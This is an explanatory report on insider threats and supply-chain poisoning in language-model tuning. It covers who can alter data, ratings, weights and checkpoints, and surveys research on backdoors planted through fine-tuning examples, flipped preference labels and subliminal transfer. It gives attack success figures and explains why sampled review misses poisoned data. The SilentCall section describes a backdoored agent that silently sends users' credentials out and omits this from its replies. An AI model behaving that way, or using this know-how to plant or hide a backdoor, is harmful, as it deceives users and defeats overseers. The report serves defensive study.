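# Insider threats and supply-chain compromise in the tuning of language models

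## Who tunes a language model and what each person can change

To build a large language model, a developer first trains a network to predict the next fragment of text, over trillions of fragments. The result is a base model, a file of billions of numbers called weights. A base model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers add these behaviors through tuning, a much shorter second stage that includes all the training and configuration between the base model and the model people use.

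Tuning a language model involves many people, who choose the examples, write ideal answers, judge which answers are better, write the training code and draft the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Each needs permission to change something, and with that permission can do damage, on purpose or by mistake. Two older fields of security deal with such damage. Insider-threat work covers harm that people do through access their own organisation gave them, and supply-chain security covers harm that arrives in the parts, data and services that go into a product.

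Poisoning means altering training data or labels so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the word more broadly, for any hostile interference during training, including tampering with the training process. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the data or by editing the weights directly. The trigger can be a strange code word, but researchers have also tried long text templates, topics and cues that work across languages, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

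### From base weights to release

Most companies keep their tuning data and code private. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models in late 2025, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, using 1,024 graphics processors. Pretraining took about 47 of those days and tuning about nine.

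Data curators act first. They decide which sources to use, what to filter out and in what proportions to mix the rest. Olmo 3's curators built a separate dataset for each training stage: worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems for trial-and-error practice. According to a developer's summary in Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, the team distilled its main recipes from leading open and closed models. Much of the training data therefore came from older models, and curators also had to choose which models to copy. These choices shape much of a model's behaviour. For example, the team wanted concise replies from Olmo 3 Instruct, the version without step-by-step reasoning, and one of its methods was to adjust the length of the answers in its preference data. This is legitimate curation, but a poisoner would also alter the training data to change how the model behaves.

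Automatic filters and other curators usually check the data. In *AI Integrity*, a study of tampering with advanced AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say developers probably vet tuning data less rigorously than pretraining data, because they expect outsiders to poison the public web and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. The study includes no measurements of this. Banerjee and Aarne also say that most tuning data comes from private sources, so an attacker needs insider access to poison it. That seems roughly right for a closed company, although, as they note, users can reward bad answers with a thumbs-up if the company trains on user feedback. It fits less well for a team that downloads public datasets or copies another firm's model, because some of the data was then written outside the team.

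Supervised fine-tuning comes next and trains the model to reproduce ideal answers to a set of prompts. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes OpenAI's outline of the same order, in which a pretrained base model is then fine-tuned on a broad set of ideal responses. Staff or contractors write these answers or correct ones that a model drafted. A contractor can change only the examples assigned to them, and a supervisor or curator typically reads a sample of those.

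The tuning engineer who runs the job can change far more: the list of data files, the settings, the training code and the weights that come out. Software teams commonly require a colleague to read a code change before it takes effect, but nobody can read a change to the weights in that way. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, a guide for security staff and developers, treats manual analysis of weights as impossible because there are too many.

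Engineers often leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when loaded with it. LoRA, the best-known kind, adds the product of two thin grids of numbers, B and A, to a large grid W in the model, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, and B and A are 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, the adapter holds about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Its small size makes it easy to store, share and swap. Li and colleagues treat publishing a backdoored adapter for others to download as a separate kind of access, alongside control of training data, control of weights, and use of a company's online fine-tuning service.

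Worked examples give the model something to imitate. Preference data, the record of which of two answers a rater judged better, gives it a direction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers train a second model on these records, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. They commonly fit the scores so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of being preferred. A two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 88%. The rater only ranks the answers, and all the scores are derived from those rankings. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model being tuned produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the tuned model's weights towards higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts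 the weights directly from the ranked pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

The Olmo 3 team trains the model with direct preference optimization (DPO) and then with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the result, such as a sum or a piece of code. The team extended the method to general chat, where no program can determine which answer is right. With verifiable rewards, whoever writes the checking program has the influence that a rater would otherwise have. Developers usually have a second rater judge the same item and a supervisor spot-check the ratings, and they use code review for the checking program.

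Evaluators then test the candidate model. OpenAI's 2025 account of how it updates ChatGPT describes test sets for mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, followed by spot checks and expert testing. The company reasonably treats the test scores as only a proxy for usefulness. An evaluator normally cannot change the weights but can change the tests, the pass mark and the reported result, and so can affect whether colleagues find out that something is wrong. The Olmo team removes test questions from its training data, which also matters for security because a person who can write to both the training data and the tests can make a bad model pass.

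Two steps remain before a model is released. Someone writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. The prompt is plain text, so changing it requires no training run, and an edit reaches every user of that product at once. The release engineer then moves a checkpoint, one saved copy of the weights, into service. Google points out that checkpoints typically contain only the numbers, with no record of their origin, and that an attacker could modify or swap the file during deployment. It proposes checking the file's provenance, a record of where data, code or weights came from and who changed them, and its signature, a cryptographic mark that shows who approved the file and that it has not changed since. Without either, a release engineer has little besides the file name to identify the checkpoint.

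### The human in the loop

A "human in the loop" is usually a safeguard, a person who reviews what a machine proposes and can stop it. Developers also rely on people to judge a model's answers during tuning, because nobody has managed to define in code what makes an answer helpful, honest or cruel. These judgements become training data and affect how the model behaves in every later conversation, so the people responsible for keeping the model good also have the access needed to corrupt it.

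Google's primer gives the example of an insider who labels images by hand for a model that detects abuse. The insider mislabels some of them, "intentionally or unintentionally", and the finished model becomes worse at recognising certain types of abuse. Google offers this as an illustration, not a recorded incident, and an image classifier is simpler than a chatbot. But a rater who marks the worse of two answers as the better can harm a chatbot's training in the same way. The labeller's motive matters a great deal for prevention and discipline, but the same wrong labels produce the same training result whatever the motive.

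When an automatic labeller replaces human ones, whoever maintains it can alter every label with one edit, whereas a human labeller could alter only their own share. Google notes that bugs in an automatic labeller can also spoil the data. NIST notes that developers may deliberately gather feedback data from a large number of human participants. Using many raters reduces each person's influence but gives more people some influence.

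### What counts as an insider

In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. CISA's examples include contractors, vendors and the people who develop the organisation's products, so the definition covers both a tuning engineer on the payroll and a rater at an outside labelling firm. The threat is that an insider will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm.

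*Reducing Insider Risk*, from CPNI, Britain's former protective-security authority, defined an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. CPNI's successor, NPSA, dropped exploitation from the definition in May 2023, partly because its research indicated that unintentional acts also cause harm. A definition between these two is more useful for tuning: an insider is a person with authorised access who causes harm through it, knowingly or not.

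A malicious insider intends the harm. A careless insider causes it by error or neglect, like the curator who loads last month's unfiltered file. Two further cases cut across that division because they concern how a person came to act:

- A coerced insider makes the change under threat. OSAC's *The Enemy Within* (2018), a US State Department briefing for companies, lists coercion among the motives of insiders, next to money, revenge and ideology. The change is deliberate, so technical controls have to treat it as they would a malicious one, but a confidential way to report pressure might prevent it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) includes such channels in its proposed list of what AI developers should report to regulators.
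- A planted insider takes the job in order to do the damage, or on behalf of an outside sponsor. OSAC puts people whom an outsider recruits after they are hired under the same label.

Outsiders play a part in a sizable minority of known insider cases. In case data from Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017), outsiders had recruited or induced 157 malicious insiders (14.0% of the total), and 238 (21.3%) had colluded with at least one outsider. The cases come from workplaces in general and exclude insiders who were never caught, so they cannot give a rate for AI companies. Anthropic stated in February 2026 that sophisticated insiders were out of scope for ASL-3, its security standard at the time, because defending against them required more than the company had yet achieved.

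Banerjee and Aarne identify both executives and junior engineers as potential insider threats. Executives often have the authority to override security controls and can pass off unusual access as business need. Junior engineers handle training pipelines and weights directly and attract less notice.

The term "insider" could arguably include AI models. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person". A model that writes training examples or grades answers has a form of write access, but the people who gave it that access are insiders in the ordinary sense.

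### Two senses of "supply chain"

In the narrow sense, an organisation's supply chain is the components and services it obtains from others, such as a downloaded base model, a public dataset or labelling by an outside firm. In the broad sense, it also includes the organisation's own staff and every step they carry out in producing the model. An employee who poisons the company's own preference data compromises the supply chain only in the broad sense.

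Official guidance is inconsistent about whether "supply chain" covers only what an organisation buys in or also its own work. NIST starts from reliance on third-party dependencies, then adds "data collection and scoring" as a new type of dependency in AI, without limiting it to work that an organisation buys in. Google is closer to the broad sense and wants the model's supply-chain metadata to include a record of the human rating process. An insider in tuning is already a supply-chain problem if the term includes in-house work, but otherwise needs a separate category, such as "Malicious LLM Tuner" in a 2024 proposal at OWASP, a software-security community.

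### Roles, access and checks

Developers publish little about who approves which change, so the right-hand column below gives ordinary engineering practice for each kind of object. A particular company may do more or less. In a small team, one person may fill several of these roles, and the person with access to make a change can then also be the one who checks it.

| Role | What the person can write to | Usual check |
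|---|---|---|
| Data curator | Choice, filtering and mixture of training data | Automatic filters; review by other curators; trial training runs |
| Contractor or staff writer | Individual prompts and ideal answers | A supervisor or curator reads a sample |
| Rater or labeller | Preference data and labels | Other raters judge the same items; spot checks |
| Tuning engineer | Training code, settings, reward model or checking program, adapters, weights | Code review; logs of training runs; evaluation of the resulting model |
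| Evaluator | Test sets, pass marks, reported results | Colleagues who repeat the tests or review the release decision |
| System-prompt author | Standing instructions for every conversation | Review of the text before it goes live, where the team treats it like code |
| Release engineer | Which saved weights and adapters go into service, and with what configuration | Second approval; comparison with a signature or provenance record, where one exists |
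| Executive | Any of the above, by instruction or by overriding a control | Board or outside oversight, usually after the fact |

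## Harm through training examples

People who write or select training examples affect a model's weights only indirectly, through a training program that adjusts the weights. The program uses every example in the file and receives no information about who wrote an example or why. The damage a few bad examples can do therefore depends on the loss, the quantity the program minimises.

### How poisoned examples enter the loss

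In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt x with a target answer y. A model with weights θ gives that answer a probability p(y | x, θ), the product of the probabilities it gives to each successive fragment of the answer. Training looks for the weights that minimise

L(θ) = − Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ),

a sum over all the examples. A target answer with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore consists mostly of making unlikely target answers more likely.

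Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, write the poisoned case as the same sum over a larger dataset, the clean examples plus the poisoned ones. The sum then splits into two parts:

L(θ) = − Σ_clean log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) − Σ_poisoned log p(yⱼ* | g(xⱼ, t), θ).

Here t is the trigger, g(xⱼ, t) is a prompt with the trigger in it, and yⱼ* is the answer the attacker wants. If t appears in no clean example, training can lower the poisoned sum by changing the model's answers to prompts that contain t. No term in the clean sum gets worse as long as the change affects only those prompts. If the trigger were the word "please", many clean examples would pair it with an ordinary answer, and each would counteract the change.

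Clean examples do not necessarily cancel out a few poisoned ones, even when they greatly outnumber them, because they contain no triggered prompts and so have little effect on how the model answers such prompts. Their influence also shrinks as training goes on. When the answer is a single token, an example pushes up the score of its target with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that target. A clean example with p = 0.99 therefore contributes 0.01, while a poisoned one with p = 0.01 contributes 0.99.

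In practice the two sums share the same weights, so some interference is possible. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated its size exactly for a toy case, a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker adds a trigger to a share π of the points in one class and flips their labels. Accuracy on clean points then changes only by a term proportional to π², so poisoning 1% of the class changes it by roughly one part in ten thousand. A single neuron is far simpler than a language model, and they fixed what the neuron learns at its ideal value to keep the problem solvable. Their result gives reason to expect that ordinary tests will miss a backdoor, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do in real models.

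### A common vocabulary for attacks

Researchers have used terms inconsistently when describing poisoning experiments. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers and found, for example, that in one paper "stealthiness" meant that the poison was hard to detect, while in another it meant that only a small share of the data was poisoned. They proposed a threat model that describes an attack by four choices and measures it by six metrics.

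The attacker chooses a poison set (which data points to use), a trigger function (how to alter the input), a poison behaviour (what the output should become) and a deployment. Deployment covers whether the attacker changes only the data or also the training procedure, and whether anyone must later alter an input to set off the behaviour. With what the review calls an identity trigger, the attacker changes only the labels, and inputs that already have the right property set off the behaviour without being altered.

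| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Average score, from 0 to 1, for whether outputs on triggered test inputs show the intended behaviour |
| Clean performance | Average performance on test inputs without the trigger |
| Efficiency | How the first two metrics vary with the poison rate, the number of poisoned training examples divided by the number of all training examples |
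| Persistence | Attack success rate after a later change to the model, such as further fine-tuning or a defence |
| Clean label | Whether a human would give the poisoned examples the labels they carry |
| Stealthiness | How natural the poisoned inputs look, or how normal the finished model looks to a detection method |

The definitions have at least one flaw, because the formula for clean label is called "human label disagreement" but adds up the cases in which the human agrees. They still make it possible to ask the same questions about very different experiments.

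### An alert classifier that dismisses one user's alerts

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical security team that guards critical infrastructure and receives thousands of automated alerts, about 90% of which need no further investigation. The team sorts the alerts with a language model on its own machines, then switches to a fine-tuned version of the same model that scores better on a security benchmark. Somebody has tuned that version to dismiss alerts about a user named Alice.

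Each synthetic alert had a user name, a short text such as a report of a suspicious process, and a label of malicious or benign. The clean dataset held 1,000 alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. Karlsen and Eilertsen made 200 malicious alerts about Alice and labelled them all benign. They added 100 of these to the clean data, so that about 9% of the combined dataset was poisoned, and kept the other 100 for testing. Fendley and colleagues would call this an identity trigger with false labels, because Alice's name is already in the alert and the attacker changes only the label.

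Two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, were fine-tuned with their output restricted to two options, so the loss for each alert was −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the alert's label.

| Model and training | Accuracy on the validation set | Alice's malicious alerts labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, clean data | 96% | 20% |
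| Llama 3.1 8B, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B, no fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B, clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

A team that compares the poisoned model only with the untuned one sees accuracy rise from about 18% to 83% and has good reason to adopt it. If the team also tuned Llama on clean data, it would see that the poisoned model scores 13 points lower than the clean one.

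The results are weaker evidence of a targeted backdoor than they look. Qwen tuned on clean data already dismissed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts, so the poison accounts for at most the remaining 29 points. Both poisoned models also scored 82.7%, which is exactly 100 minus the untuned Qwen's 17.3%. If the untuned Qwen labelled every alert malicious, which would fit its 0% in the right-hand column, then 17.3% of the validation alerts were malicious. A model that labelled everything benign would then score 82.7% and dismiss every alert about Alice. Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how the poisoned models handled malicious alerts about other users, so these models may have stopped finding threats altogether, which would be a serious failure but not a backdoor.

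They propose that organisations weigh the reputation of a model's provider, take extra care with fine-tuned versions, and assess the risks thoroughly before a model makes automated decisions. They warn that conventional penetration testing may miss such a bias. This advice is sensible for a team that downloads a model, but it does little for a team whose own curator mislabelled the alerts. Reporting accuracy separately for malicious and benign alerts, and for each user, would take less work and help in both cases. This check works here because the team can list its users, whereas nobody can list every string that might serve as a trigger.

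Karlsen and Eilertsen acknowledge that the synthetic alerts all had the same structure. Real security logs are far messier. The experiment clearly illustrates the mechanism, but larger studies provide better evidence that a model can behave well in general and badly when it encounters a trigger.

### How many poisoned examples are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker must always poison a fixed share of the training data. If that were true, larger datasets would be harder to poison. At nine per cent, an attacker would need 9,000 of 100,000 examples, so a contractor who writes a few hundred would pose little danger. The research team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

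The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, each containing a trigger string followed by random gibberish. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

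A successful backdoor in this experiment makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is high when text is unpredictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model.

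The fine-tuning experiments matter more for people who tune models. Souly and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which refuses harmful requests, and trained it to comply when a trigger phrase followed the request. The dataset contained ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and an equal number of poisoned examples, which paired a harmful request and the trigger with a harmful answer. For a given number of poisoned examples, the success rate hardly changed when they increased the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They saw the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they tuned through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. A backdoor that switched the model's answers from English to German passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

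The researchers also fitted formulas to these curves. In both fine-tuning formulas, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. A dataset a hundred times larger therefore needs only about three to five more poisoned examples. The researchers caution that many other formulas would fit the same points, but any of them would have to produce a nearly flat curve.

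This finding weakens the case for using the poison rate to measure an attack's efficiency. By that measure, an attack that uses 90 poisoned examples is inefficient in a dataset of 1,000 but very efficient in one of 100,000, although the attacker has done the same work. A single contractor could plausibly write 90 examples.

The poisoning was hard to detect from the model's performance without the trigger. The researchers tuned one Llama model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and behaved properly on all of those without it. It scored 75% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 50% for a model tuned without poison and 95% for the original. Both tuned models had lost ability partly because the training data contained no multiple-choice questions.

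The figure of 250 may not hold for other behaviours or training settings. Producing gibberish and switching language are simple behaviours that are easy to measure. In one series with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the required number rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights. Further training also weakened the backdoors. Long fine-tuning on clean data brought the success rate on Llama close to zero. For the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 corrective examples, which paired German questions with English answers, cut the success rate to below 30%. A developer would need to suspect that behaviour to write such corrections, though ordinary safety training does something similar for harmful requests.

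### Harder behaviours need more

Researchers have since tested behaviours closer to what a malicious insider might want. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. When the date in its system prompt reached 2026, the agent did the requested work and also sent the user's credentials to an outside address. It did so on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and its replies never mentioned the extra command. The researchers did not need to train the agent separately to hide the command. They inserted one command into ordinary conversations and left the replies unchanged, so the model learned from replies that did not mention it. An untuned model, shown the same command and its result, mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its responses.

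They then varied the amounts of poisoned and benign data separately over 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples and above. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but this backdoor needed roughly ten times as many as the German-language one.

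The runs also support the split in the loss. Among models with the backdoor installed, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many benign as poisoned examples misfired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned than benign examples met that threshold. Benign examples with a different date confine the behaviour to the trigger. Without enough of them, the model also runs the extra command on ordinary requests, and somebody is likely to notice. An attacker therefore depends on colleagues' good data to keep the backdoor hidden.

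An engineer could not have told from the training loss how well the attack had worked. In one set of four runs that differed only in their random seed, the final losses were within 0.007 of each other, while the attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor that makes an agent download and run an attacker's program could survive clean tuning. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then tuned the models with clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and a particular company's name in a file path as the trigger, the final 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string.

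A share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. At 2,500 documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the rare-string attack worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run, so 250 documents are not enough for every kind of attack. However, success grew with model size at every setting tested, and clean tuning did not remove the backdoor. The attack had almost no effect after pretraining and emerged during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learned the conversation format in which the backdoor could act. A careful tuning team can therefore bring out a backdoor that someone else put into the base model.

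For some kinds of attack, model size does not reliably predict success. In *ToxScreen* (2026), backdoors that made models misclassify text worked at or near 100% of the time in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and also worked well at 70 billion, but succeeded only 2 to 15% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. Backdoors that changed the sentiment of answers worked in several small models but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion. Li and colleagues likewise found in their own tests that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. Insiders who can run trial trainings on the actual model therefore have an advantage, because they can find out what works while outsiders usually have to guess.

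### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In every experiment described so far, the poisoned examples contain the harmful behaviour in some form, even if only as a false label or one extra command. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning, which does not require the examples to contain the behaviour. It arises in distillation, a very common tuning practice in which developers train one model, the student, on text from another, the teacher.

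*Mechanist* (2026) and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) both describe the standard experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it in a system prompt that it loves owls. They then have it generate text unrelated to the trait, typically by continuing sequences of numbers, and discard any output with formatting defects or a possible link to the trait. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining text and ask it about its favourite animal. The student names owls more often than it did before, although the fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

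The preference usually passes only between models that share a base. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that it passes when teacher and student come from the same base model, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the shared starting weights.

Let θ₀ be the weights from which both models start, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + δ, where δ is a small change that carries the trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. One training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

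δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖²,

which cannot be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, imitation moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst leaves the distance in that direction unchanged. If the student started from other weights, it would have a different J, the expression would no longer be a square, and the guarantee would disappear. The calculation holds only for small changes and says nothing about how strongly the trait will show. But it makes the effect much less mysterious.

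More recent work has found transfer under looser conditions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that did not share starting weights, training text, size or architecture, though those experiments used base models instead of finished chat models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* also cites transfer between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. A common base model thus makes the effect more dependable but is not required.

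Many of the experiments concern harmless preferences, such as a fondness for owls, and they do not show that every trait can pass from teacher to student. But *Beyond Owls* extends the effect to backdoors and to abilities the student did not have before, including reproducing the outputs of a small random network with 420 parameters, which the teacher had learned from 50,000 examples. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits often increase along with the intended one, so a curator who knowingly used a slightly odd teacher might also pass on traits they did not know about.

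The risk is greatest when a company generates tuning data with an earlier version of the model it is tuning, because the teacher and student models then share an origin. A person who can edit the teacher's system prompt, even briefly, could in principle affect the student without adding any suspicious examples. The same could happen by accident if somebody leaves an old prompt in place.

### What a reviewer can see

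A supervisor or curator who reads a sample of the training examples can catch poisoning only if the sample includes a poisoned example and they recognise it.

A supervisor who checks a random sample of a large dataset may miss every poisoned example, because the number an attacker needs hardly grows with the dataset. If 90 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If the dataset holds 100,000 examples, the chance drops to about 36%. Reading 1% of the dataset, whatever its size, leaves a 40% chance of missing all 90. Crowdsourced instruction data is especially hard to vet, as Li and colleagues point out, and attackers can exploit that.

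Some poisoned examples are easier to spot than others. An analyst who knows that Mimikatz is a password-stealing tool would be puzzled by an alert that names it but is labeled "benign". A harmful answer after a strange phrase also stands out. But a tired reader could easily miss the extra command in *SilentCall*, which sits inside a long technical conversation that is otherwise correct. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, documents that stated the harmful rule as if it were an ordinary technical fact were harder to spot than sample conversations that acted it out, and they also worked far better (92.7% against 3.2% with the file-path trigger).

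*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trigger that depends on the length of the input. With 90 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on average. A reader who searched those samples for a suspicious phrase would find none, but might still notice the wrong answers.

Reviewers cannot detect subliminal learning by reading the training examples, however carefully. The examples are correct, a human would accept them, and the researchers have already removed everything that hints at the trait. Such data would score as clean label and natural-looking on the measures of Fendley and colleagues, but those measures don't show whether it is safe. Automated defences exist, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that several of the earlier ones work only if the defender knows which trait to look for. It is more useful for a reviewer to know which model wrote the examples,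 which base model it came from, and what system prompt it was given.

Even that record may not be enough if it covers only text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student model solely on its own outputs, each scored by a judge model with a hidden trait. The student acquired the trait through the scores.

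## Harm through human ratings

A contractor who writes a poisoned example decides what text the model will imitate, while a rater can only choose between two answers, usually written by a model. The harm a false rating can do depends on how training turns ratings into scores and uses those scores to change the model's behaviour.

### From ratings to scores

The formula already given for the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives each answer a positive strength s and assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) stands for 1 / (1 + e^−d). Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding five to both changes nothing. To train a reward model, engineers minimise

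L = − Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred for prompt x and y⁻ the one the rater rejected.

Suppose many raters compare a good answer with a bad one, and a share q prefer the good one. If d is the score gap in favour of the good answer, the average loss is −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d). The loss is lowest where its slope, σ(d) − q, is zero, so d = ln(q / (1 − q)). With q at 90%, the learned gap is ln 9, about 2.20.

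If someone flips a random 10% of the labels, the good answer wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the comparisons. The gap shrinks to about 1.52, but the reward model still scores the good answer higher. In general, flipping a random share f of the labels changes the good answer's win rate from q to q − f(2q − 1), which stays above 50% until f reaches one half. Random mistakes therefore do limited damage, and developers can tolerate fairly careless raters.

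If somebody flips every label on prompts that contain a trigger, the good answer wins only 10% of those comparisons and the gap on those prompts becomes −2.20. The gap on other prompts stays at 2.20, provided the reward model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. If triggered prompts make up 1% of the data, this requires flipping 1% of the labels. The same number of flips scattered at random would only lower the gap from 2.20 to 2.11 across all prompts.

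### From scores to behaviour

In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model π learns to earn high scores but pays a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. The optimal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β). With β = 1, a gap of 2.20 multiplies the odds of the good answer against the bad one by 9, a gap of 1.52 multiplies them by about 4.6, and a gap of −2.20 divides them by 9. A smaller β magnifies all three effects. Consistent with this, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* that backdoors took hold more strongly when they lowered β.

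DPO reaches the same solution by a shortcut. Rearranging the formula gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels when two scores are subtracted. Putting this into the reward model's loss leaves

L = − Σ log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))),

which engineers can minimise without training a reward model at all. On paper, then, a false label should do equal damage by either route. In experiments it does not.

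### How much of the poison survives training

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious rater. They took about 42,500 conversations published by Anthropic, in which raters had picked the less harmful of two answers. They added the word "SUDO" to a random share of the prompts and swapped the labels for those prompts. The table gives the results for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the safer answer got the higher score.

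| Conversations poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A perfect reversal of the reward model's preferences would lower its accuracy on prompts containing the trigger from 73% to 27%. Poisoning 5% of the data nearly does this, while accuracy on ordinary prompts barely changes. A model with 13 billion parameters was just as easy to poison, and a single-character trigger also worked.

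The chat model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr tuned it against the poisoned reward model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and the backdoor appeared only when they had poisoned at least 5% of the conversations, about 2,100. Poisoning 3% was enough if they ran PPO over the data twice or poisoned only prompts about murder, though in the second case the backdoor rarely worked on other topics. Training the reward model therefore weakens the attack only a little, and most of the weakening happens during reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that PPO can reward only answers the model produces, so the corrupted scores have little effect if the model almost never writes a harmful answer.

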